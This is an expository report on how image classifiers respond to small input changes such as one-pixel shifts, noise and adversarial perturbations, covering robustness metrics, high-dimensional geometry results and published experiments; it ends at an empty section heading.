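# Sensitivity of image classifiers to small input changes, and what it shows about the features they learn

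## What a perturbation test measures

An image classifier is a program that labels what a digital picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A perturbation test instead checks whether the label changes when an experimenter alters a picture slightly, in a controlled way that should not affect the correct label. The alteration, called a perturbation, may be a one-pixel shift, faint noise, a new background or a slight change made by an image-generating model. Many classifiers with high accuracy change their labels in these tests. This matters to researchers because it affects reliability and may reveal what a network has learned, such as whether it labels a picture "otter" because of the otter or because of river water, fur texture and fine patterns that people do not notice.

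### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most networks in this literature take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic, with weights learned from example pictures, reduces them to one score per class, called a logit. Write $z_j(x)$ for the logit of class $j$ on image $x$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, and the predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the largest:

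$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}, \qquad f(x) = \arg\max_j \, p_j(x).$$

With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier labels even an image of pure static. The standard benchmark is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10, a common smaller substitute, has ten classes and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

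A convolutional network slides small filters of learned weights across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Pooling layers then replace each small neighbourhood of a map with its maximum or mean. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the result as a "highly condensed representation of the image", which the last few layers use to classify it. Perturbation tests usually use ResNet-50, a convolutional network with fifty layers.

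*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches. A standard input yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and passes the sequence through self-attention layers, in which every patch can draw information from every other. A final layer computes the class scores from one extra vector that is processed along with the patches. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears, but a transformer has to learn nearly all of this from data. When trained on ImageNet alone, the paper's transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets. After pre-training on about 300 million pictures, the best reached 88.55% accuracy on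 ImageNet.

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, needs no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, which were trained together on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, one writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, measures the cosine similarity between each sentence's vector and the picture's, and applies a softmax to the scaled similarities. This "zero-shot" method scored 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples. An image encoder can also be used without text, by freezing it and training a single layer on top, called a "linear probe", to produce class scores. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common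 Perturbations* (2026) reports 86.6% on ImageNet for a linear probe on DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled pictures, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for one on a newer encoder.

### The measures

Take $N$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and a perturbation $t$ that turns $x_i$ into $t(x_i)$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy drop is accuracy on unchanged images minus accuracy on perturbed ones:

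$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i))=y_i].$$

Some studies instead report the ratio of accuracy on perturbed images to accuracy on clean ones, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) does in its comparison of 326 models. The choice of measure matters when models differ in clean accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 20% are both drops of 20 percentage points, but the first model keeps three quarters of its accuracy and the second keeps half.

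Consistency leaves the correct label out. It is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under a perturbation drawn at random from a set $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Pr_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[f(t(x_i)) = f(x_i)\big].$$

The flip rate is one minus this. Published versions differ in what they compare. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, compares two randomly shifted copies of a picture with each other, rather than one copy with the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, mostly compare successive frames of a short sequence. They also define "flip rate" differently, as a network's share of flips divided by the share for AlexNet, a network from 2012. In this report, the term means the share of flips without that division.

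A classifier's accuracy can stay the same even when some of its predictions flip. For example, it might get 800 of 1,000 images right before a one-pixel shift and a different set of 800 right after it.

| | Right after the shift | Wrong after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 140 |

The accuracy drop is zero, but 120 answers changed, so the flip rate is at least 12%. It could be as high as 26%, because some or all of the 140 images in the last cell may have changed from one wrong label to another. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that locate the item on a computer screen that an instruction refers to. Changing the visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right, but the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

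High consistency does not prove that a classifier is good. A classifier that labels every image "dog" has a consistency of 100%. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) found that many wrong answers from networks trained on retinal scans were stable under perturbation.

A flip may also be trivial, if two classes were nearly tied beforehand. For this reason Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report a second number beside the flip rate, the mean absolute change in the probability of the top class. With $c_i = f(x_i)$, the class that wins on the unchanged image,

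$$\text{mean change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\,p_{c_i}(t(x_i)) - p_{c_i}(x_i)\,\big|.$$

This formula tracks the probability of the same class before and after the change. Comparing the highest probability before with the highest probability after would show no change when a confident "otter" became an equally confident "beaver". Near-ties between classes do not explain every changed prediction. In models that answer questions about pictures, *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) traced changed answers to large movements in probability rather than small ones near a tie.

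The logits show how flips and confidence are connected. Call the gap between the highest and second-highest logit the margin $\gamma$, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that a perturbation causes in the logits. Kalita and Singh prove that a flip requires

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 ,$$

where the double bars stand for the length of the list as a vector. With a margin of 2, the logits have to move by at least 1.41. A flip rate therefore mixes two quantities, how many images lie close to a boundary between classes and how far the outputs travel. On unperturbed test sets the second had little to do with being right. Among images with similar margins, the distance travelled separated wrong answers from correct ones barely better than chance (0.515, where guessing gives 0.5).

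Worst-case accuracy replaces the random draw with a search. It is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under the most damaging perturbation in the set:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \mathbf{1}[f(t(x_i))=y_i].$$

In the example above, worst-case accuracy is 74% when the set contains only the unshifted and the shifted picture. This number cannot rise as the set grows, so it can't be interpreted without a description of the set and of the search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tried every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations. They also used a "worst-of-k" search, which needs less computation because it draws k combinations at random and keeps the most harmful. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, use a variant that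 compares the perturbed answers with the classifier's own first answer instead of the correct label. For ResNet-50 and one-pixel shifts, this variant gave 86.45%, compared with a consistency of 94.5%.

### How large is a small change?

Shifts are naturally measured in pixels, and there are two kinds. In a crop shift, the experimenter cuts two overlapping 224-pixel windows from a larger picture, so part of the scene leaves the frame at one edge and new content enters at the opposite edge, as when a camera turns slightly. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. This keeps all the information and is convenient for theory, but cameras don't produce cyclic shifts.

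The size of random noise is its standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 255). Blur, fog and compression have no common unit, and Hendrycks and Dietterich grade each of their 15 corruptions in five levels of severity. For arbitrary changes $\delta$ to the pixel values, researchers use two norms:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|.$$

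The L2 norm combines the changes to all the values in a picture, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ on a picture with $D$ values has an L2 norm of about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, or 19 for a standard input.

Neither norm matches what people see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an ImageNet picture of a goldfinch with the bird replaced by a pineapple. Its L2 distance from the original is also 19. Engstrom and colleagues point out the opposite problem with shifts, which people barely notice but which can be very large in either norm. For example, moving a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by the full range.

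### Generative models, latent space and image likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of images, meaning which are common and which are rare, and can produce new ones. Many such models start from a code $z$, a list of numbers drawn at random, and a decoder network $G$ turns the code into a picture $G(z)$. The space of these codes is the latent space. Neighbouring codes usually give similar pictures, and a step in a suitable direction may turn a head or change the light. To perturb a real photograph this way, one searches for a code that reproduces it, moves the code a little and decodes the result. The size of the perturbation is the distance the code moves in latent space, and the change in pixels may be large and still look natural. However, the reproduction is seldom exact, and the procedure doesn't guarantee that a perturbed picture of an otter still shows an otter.

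Some generative models also assign each picture a probability density $p(x)$, its image likelihood. Densities over thousands of dimensions are absurdly large or small numbers, so papers give the logarithm, or bits per dimension:

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}.$$

Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension changes the density by a factor of about $2^{307}$. Autoregressive models, which predict an image one value at a time, and normalising flows, which transform noise into images through reversible steps, compute the density exactly. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models usually provide a bound on it, and generative adversarial networks provide neither.

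Image likelihood $p(x)$ compares pictures and needs no labels, whereas a classifier's confidence comes from probabilities $p_j(x)$ that compare labels for a given picture. A perturbation can change either without changing the other. Likelihood could therefore help check whether a perturbed picture is still an ordinary one, provided that it responds to what the picture shows and not only to properties such as smoothness. A generative model trained with labels can also classify pictures by itself, and is then called a generative classifier. It computes $p(x \mid y)$, the likelihood of the picture under each label $y$, and picks the label with the highest value, weighted by class frequency if some classes are more common than others.

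### From sensitivity to features

Object features are properties of the named object, such as its shape, parts and surface. Context features are the background and co-occurring objects that help to predict the label. Perturbation tests can suggest which kind a classifier relies on. The classifier seems to rely on something other than the object if its answer changes when only the rest of the image is altered, or stays the same when the object is removed.

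Most of the literature tests for sensitivity to meaningless changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) argued that insensitivity to meaningful changes is just as much a defect, and that the usual tests miss it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents a way to measure this insensitivity in models that answer questions about pictures. The procedure finds the region that a question concerns, blurs only that region, and measures how far the distribution over possible answers moves, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A value near zero means that the model gives much the same answer when the relevant region is blurred.

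How much we can conclude from a changed label depends on how cleanly the perturbation separates the object from its surroundings. If an experimenter replaces the background in a photo of a dog, leaves the dog's pixels alone and sees the label change, the output clearly depends on the background. A one-pixel shift or added noise alters the dog's pixels as well as the background. If the label changes in that case, the output depends on something that the perturbation changed and that people ignore, which may well be a property of the dog.

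Even a clean separation can mislead, because the perturbed picture may be unlike anything in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures treated in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had therefore survived, and the original network failed largely because the input was unfamiliar. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares of a flatworm picture, and a ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle. Across many pictures, its predictions shifted towards mazes, crosswords and cartons, even when the squares covered the least relevant regions first. A vision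 transformer's predictions were far more stable when patches were left out of its input sequence instead. Familiarity is also a matter of degree. Azulay and Weiss measure it as training similarity (which they call typicality), the average correlation between a test image's features in a late layer of ResNet-50 and those of its ten nearest training images.

Retraining removes the strangeness of the altered pictures but produces a different network, so it shows which information the pictures contain and not which information the original network used. The 63.53% also points to a weakness in tests that delete the object, because pictures contain a lot of redundant evidence. If a classifier can recognise a boat from either the hull or the water, its answer will stay the same when either one alone is removed. An unchanged answer shows that what remained was sufficient, but the classifier may still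 have used what was removed.

Sometimes a perturbation really does change the correct label. A crop shift can push a small object out of the frame, which is why Shifman and Weiss restrict their tests to pictures where the object stays fully visible. Limiting the norm of a change doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same either. On handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also examined a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test digits, no change of L-infinity norm up to 0.4 could alter its answer. Within that limit, they made digits by hand that people read as a different number, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12% of them. It was very stable by the usual measure, but it was usually wrong on these pictures because it kept its original answer. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance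 measure that always respects human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

The remaining difficulty is that a classifier can use a feature without using it stably. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this precise for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. They treat a feature as any function $g$ from images to numbers, scaled to mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

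$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma' > 0.$$

A feature that equals the label for 90% of images and its opposite for the rest has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, so using it helps a network trained for accuracy. If a faint perturbation can set the feature's sign at will, its worst-case correlation is −1. The definition doesn't restrict where in the image the feature appears. In a photo of a dog, it could be the fine texture of the coat, in which case the network was relying on the dog even though the perturbation flipped its prediction.

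## How sensitive a classifier must be in theory

A classifier may label a picture correctly despite heavy random noise but mislabel it when someone alters every pixel value by less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Researchers call a change chosen to do this an adversarial perturbation. The two results are compatible because both follow from the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions, and both occur even in a classifier much simpler than a neural network.

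### Noise near a flat boundary

A picture with $D$ pixel values can be treated as a point $x$ in $D$-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface on which the two highest logits are equal. If this surface is flat near $x$ and lies at distance $r$, the shortest change that reaches it is $r\,w$, where $w$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the surface that points from $x$ toward it.

Now add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that lies along $w$ brings the picture closer to the boundary. That part is the sum $w\cdot\eta = \sum_k w_k\eta_k$, whose variance is $\sigma^2\sum_k w_k^2 = \sigma^2$, because $w$ has length 1. The noise causes an error when this sum exceeds $r$, so

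$$\Pr[\text{error}] = \Pr[w\cdot\eta > r] = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad \lVert\eta\rVert_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{D},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions, but its push towards the boundary does not.

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has $D$ = 150,528 values, so $\sqrt{D}$ is about 388. If the boundary lies at distance $r = 1$, the shortest change that reaches it has length 1. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that length alters each value by 0.0026, or two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. For noise to cause errors 1% of the time, $r/\sigma$ must equal 2.33, so $\sigma$ must be about 0.43 and the noise must be about 167 times longer than the shortest damaging change. With $\sigma = 0.1$, which is plainly visible, the error probability is below one in $10^{23}$.

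The difference arises because the chosen change moves every pixel value in the direction that narrows the gap between the logits, so 150,528 tiny effects add up. With random noise, about half of the effects widen the gap and largely cancel the others.

### From flat boundaries to real networks

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, established the gap between random and worst-case changes for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to curved boundaries and to cases between the two extremes. They let an attacker pick the most damaging change, but only within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The shortest damaging change then has a length of about

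$$\sqrt{D/m}\; r.$$

When $m = D$, the attacker can change the image in any direction and needs a change of length only $r$. When $m = 1$, the attacker can move only along one random line and needs a change of order $\sqrt{D}\,r$. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the change must be ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be too faint to see.

The result requires a boundary that is nearly flat at the relevant scale. The largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it must have a radius of at least about $5rD/m$, or $500r$ when $m$ is 1% of $D$. Fawzi and colleagues could not compute this curvature for real networks, so they tested the prediction directly. They searched random subspaces around 1,000 pictures for each of four networks, including two trained on ImageNet. With $m$ between 1% and 100% of $D$, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to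 1.10 times the predicted ones. They also built a perturbation entirely from faint, scattered copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" that made a network output the label "pineapple". *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives similar relations for sparse noise, correlated noise and the rounding of pixel values.

The formula for a flat boundary also works in reverse. If a classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, the boundary should lie at

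$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to ask whether adversarial perturbations are surprisingly small. For a CIFAR-10 picture, an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies that the boundary is 0.23 away, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they found the noise level at which each picture reached a 1% error rate, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. This evidence suggests that the networks' mistakes in noise are enough to explain the short distances, without a strange, intricate boundary.

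For single pictures, the distance implied by noise agrees only loosely with the distance at which an attack succeeds. For a panda, the share of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle" implied a distance of 0.246 to that class, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any class reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit without assuming a flat boundary, but the limit applies to the noisy copies instead of the original picture. If any classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary attains this limit, and no other shape keeps errors further away. The five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to it. A network near the limit can move its errors further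 from noisy pictures only by making fewer errors in noise. They found one exception to the link between the two kinds of stability, a network for handwritten digits that had a boundary far from flat and resisted small chosen changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

### Vulnerability that random tests miss

Measuring error rates in noise is cheap, so one might hope to use random changes to find out whether a classifier has a boundary dangerously close by. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, prove that this usually fails. If a flat boundary lies at distance $r$ and a tester draws changes at random from a ball of radius $\delta$, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

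$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - r^2/\delta^2\right)^{D/2}.$$

With $\delta = 10r$ and a standard ImageNet input, this is below $10^{-328}$.

The paper's simplest model shows that a classifier can be sensitive to small changes and still be extremely accurate. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions, with centres $2\epsilon$ apart, and the classifier divides them with a plane halfway between the centres. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the balls would overlap almost completely in three dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about 0.05 from the dividing plane and on the correct side of it. The paper's formulas give an error rate below two in a million for evenly filled balls. A change of length 0.1 in a chosen direction can flip the classification of all but two in a million points, while a random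 change of length 0.5 flips at most 0.4%.

This result depends on the gap between the classes. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random changes flipped about the same share of points in any number of dimensions. Random tests can therefore detect a boundary that runs through the data, but they miss one that stays a small, fixed distance away from it.

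Real networks showed the same contrast, though less sharply. A simple attack changed a ResNet-50's answers on 94.2% of correctly classified ImageNet pictures. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, all ten times as large as the successful attack. At least one random change altered the answer on 2.5% of the pictures. For networks that distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, the figure was about 41%. If the boundary between those classes were flat and lay at the distance the attack found, the expected figure would be only about three pictures in 100,000.

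Much of that discrepancy may come from the attack, which moves each picture in a single direction, so it gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a boundary 40% closer than the attack's estimate would be enough to produce one success in 2,000 draws. On ImageNet, the boundary would have to be about 12 times closer, so curvature probably also matters for the few pictures affected.

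Ford and colleagues found that training with noise moderately increased the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found little effect, but they counted the pictures whose classification an attack of length up to 5 could change, and that count can stay the same while the distances grow.

### Limits that hold for every classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that the distance $r$, taken as given so far, must be small for most images in all but one class, whatever the classifier. They consider every possible image of $n \times n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and a finite number of brightness levels. A class is the set of all images that receive a given label, and it is "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Classes do not overlap, so at most one can contain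 more than half. For any $c > 0$, the share of images in an interesting class that keep their label under every change to $2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$ channel values is less than $2e^{-2c^2}$.

The proof connects two images whenever they differ in exactly one channel value. Any set containing at most half of the images grows very quickly as one repeatedly adds neighbouring images. If a sizeable part of a class lay many steps from the edge of the class, adding neighbours to that part for the same number of steps would produce a set larger than the class. But every image in that set would still have to belong to the class, which is impossible.

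For 224 × 224 colour images, the theorem implies that changing at most 634 of an image's 150,528 values is enough to move it out of its class, for 99% of the images in every interesting class. With 256 brightness levels, a companion result implies that a change with an L2 norm of about 6.3 is enough. By the same measure, two images drawn at random from all possible ones are about 158 apart.

However, almost all of these images are static. A classifier has to give static some label, so the class "otter" is mostly meaningless pixel arrays, and photographs of otters are a tiny fraction of it. All the photographs could belong to the 1% that the theorem leaves out, so it doesn't establish anything about the pictures people use to test classifiers. Dai and Gifford point out that the theorem also applies to human judgement. If a person labels meaningful images and leaves static unlabelled, a small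 change is enough to turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. Dai and Gifford suggest line drawings as an example of how few pixels can carry meaning.

Other theorems do take account of how real images are distributed, but they need the images in a class to be widely spread. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one by Shafahi and colleagues. If the density of a class never exceeds $U$, and the classifier gives that class less than half of the space, the share of its images that are misclassified or have an adversarial perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ is at least

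$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

For a class spread evenly over all possible images, $U = 1$, and more than 99% of the class would be vulnerable to changes of length 1. If each pixel value in the class instead stays within half of its range, $U$ is at least $2^{150{,}528}$. This restriction is mild compared with what makes a picture look like an otter, yet the formula then gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 182, more than the typical distance between two random images.

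Measurements also suggest that the distribution of real pictures does not make the observed vulnerability unavoidable. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a method that searches for a region of a given probability with as few test pictures near it as possible. If a classifier made errors only in that region, small changes could cause errors on only a few pictures. Prescott, Zhang and Evans improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021). They estimated that the distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures would allow an imperfect classifier to withstand all changes of up to 8/255 per value on more than 93% of pictures. Their estimate does not show how to train such a classifier, or that training could produce one.

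In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) reached a compatible result on an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary. When they allowed only changes that left a picture the task could have produced, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Most of the rest were near the correct boundary and looked like hard cases.

Dimension still seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled the same pictures to several resolutions and found that each class filled a rapidly shrinking part of the space as resolution rose. This contradicts an assumption of the theorems about inevitable errors, but adversarial perturbations still became easier to find. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

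### When stability becomes a fault

If small damaging changes are not inevitable for natural pictures, a classifier could be trained to give the same answer for all inputs within a fixed distance of each picture, but that distance is hard to choose. In the earlier example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple was a change with the same L2 norm as faint noise over the whole picture. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will correctly ignore the noise but will also miss the replacement of the bird.

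Tramèr and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the length of the shortest change that turns a picture into one people would put in another class. When the norm disagrees with human judgement, some change longer than $\epsilon^*$ leaves the class the same to people. A classifier that is stable only up to $\epsilon^*$ may still misclassify the picture after that change. If it is stable beyond $\epsilon^*$, it must misclassify some picture whose class has changed, because it keeps its original answer.

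They observed this trade-off on handwritten digits. Among digits that people read as a new number after each pixel value was changed by up to 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, and a network designed to resist such changes agreed on 8%. When they trained networks to withstand increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell. Networks that also saw shifted and rotated digits in training did better, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

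A classifier can ignore real changes to an image and still score well on ordinary test pictures. Tramèr and colleagues use a small artificial task to explain why. One number in each input, equal to +½ or −½, defines the correct label. Another, equal to +1 or −1, has the same sign as the first in about 99% of the collected data, because whoever assembled the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only the second number is right about 99% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over ½ to the first number reverses the correct label without affecting the classifier. Its high accuracy and stability both come from relying on the wrong property. In digit data, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, since it helps to predict an 8 and small changes barely affect it.

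### Why the size of a damaging change does not identify a feature

The formula $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ depends on the distance $r$ to the boundary but not on its direction $w$, because Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions. For example, two classifiers could both have flat boundaries at distance 1 from a picture of an otter, with all the weight of $w$ on the otter's pixels in one and on the water in the other. They would have the same error rate in noise at every $\sigma$, and their shortest damaging changes would be equally long, so only the direction of those changes would distinguish them.

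Geometry explains why random changes have to be so much longer than chosen ones. It does not determine $r$, which depends on the data and the training, or how the boundary lies relative to changes that cameras produce. A one-pixel shift, for example, moves each picture in one particular direction that is neither random nor the worst possible, so researchers have to measure how often it changes the label.

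## How often a small shift changes the answer

In an experiment by Azulay and Weiss, moving an image by one pixel changed between 5% and nearly 30% of the labels that standard ImageNet networks gave. The rate depended on the network and the shifting method.

### Four ways to change a picture by one pixel

Azulay and Weiss drew 1,000 ImageNet pictures at random and tested six convolutional networks: VGG16 and ResNet-50 in two separately trained versions each, InceptionResNetV2 and DenseNet121. These are historical networks now, although ResNet-50 is still a common reference. Each network labelled every picture before and after a one-pixel change, which the experimenters made in four ways:

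- **Crop.** They cut a random square from the photograph, as in training, resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black border.** They shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position in a black 224 × 224 frame, and moved it by one pixel. The frame keeps the entire photograph, but few training pictures have such borders.
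- **Inpainted border.** They did the same but filled the border with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- **Rescaling.** They kept the black border and the position, and changed the size of the photograph by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

For the five networks with exact figures in the paper, cropping changed 5% to 14% of labels, and moving the picture within a black border changed 11% to 29%. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed a great deal, at 6.1% and 14% for crops and 20% and 29% for black borders, so networks with the same architecture can differ in stability.

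The picture's smaller size may also contribute to the higher rates, along with the unfamiliar border. A one-pixel shift is 1% of the width of a 100-pixel picture but only 0.4% of the width of a full-size crop, and the shrunken picture contains less detail.

The probability of the original top class changed by 0.03 to 0.06 on average with crops, and by 0.03 to 0.09 with black borders. These averages include pictures that kept their label, so near-ties are unlikely to explain all the flips. Each protocol applied the same small change to every picture, without any search for a harmful one.

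### The most damaging shift

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the shift that did the most harm to each picture. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The pictures were 299 pixels wide, and a random shift of up to 24 pixels in each direction lowered accuracy to 73.2%. When they tried a grid of 25 shifts and used the worst one for each picture, accuracy fell to 60.4%. When they also rotated the pictures by up to 30 degrees, accuracy was 63.4% for random combinations of shift and rotation, and 31.4% for the worst combinations they tried.

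A 24-pixel shift can cut off part of the object, so the researchers repeated the test on pictures with a black margin, which kept the whole scene in view. They used networks trained on pictures with the same margin. On ImageNet, the worst shift still reduced accuracy from 73.6% to 28.0%, so lost content cannot be the main cause. On CIFAR-10, the margin raised worst-case accuracy under shifts from 66.2% to 83.4%, which suggests that lost content matters for very small pictures.

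The shifts and rotations that cause errors form an irregular pattern, so a small step that makes the network less accurate does not reliably lead to a position where it fails. An attack that started from a random shift and rotation and followed the gradient towards larger errors reduced accuracy only to 63.1%, while trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst reduced it to 47.8%.

Training a network to withstand small adversarial changes to pixel values did not make it resistant to shifts. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way kept 34.1% accuracy under the worst shift of up to three pixels, while an ordinary network kept 89.8%.

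When Engstrom and colleagues added random shifts and rotations to ImageNet training, worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. It rose to 52.8% when they trained on the most harmful of ten random combinations of shift and rotation for each picture.

### Neighbouring video frames

Video offers a natural version of the test, because a camera or its subject usually moves only slightly from one frame to the next. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built two test sets from 3,139 videos. They chose one frame from each video and collected up to ten frames on each side of it, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four experts compared each chosen frame with its neighbors and removed about 19% of the pairs, mostly because the label was wrong or because motion, blur or a new background had noticeably changed the picture.

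The researchers scored each classifier on the worst remaining frame of each video. Across 45 models, the median accuracy drop was 16 percentage points on one set and 10 on the other. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 52.5% on the first set. An earlier study they cite, which used a less strict measure and no human review, found a loss of about 3 points over the same interval for the best classifiers.

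Further training on video frames raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on the first set to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at 15.1 points. On the second set, the drop shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. Shankar and colleagues also considered whether the classifiers failed because video compression had degraded some frames. Networks trained on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures had drops about as large as before, which counts against that explanation.

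Neighbouring frames differ in more than position. An animal may turn its head, and the light or focus may change. In one example from Azulay and Weiss, an otter's posture changed imperceptibly between frames, but the network's probability for the correct class fell abruptly. The video results therefore confirm that classifiers are fragile on unedited pictures, but do not measure the effect of shifts alone.

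### Labels and features in newer networks

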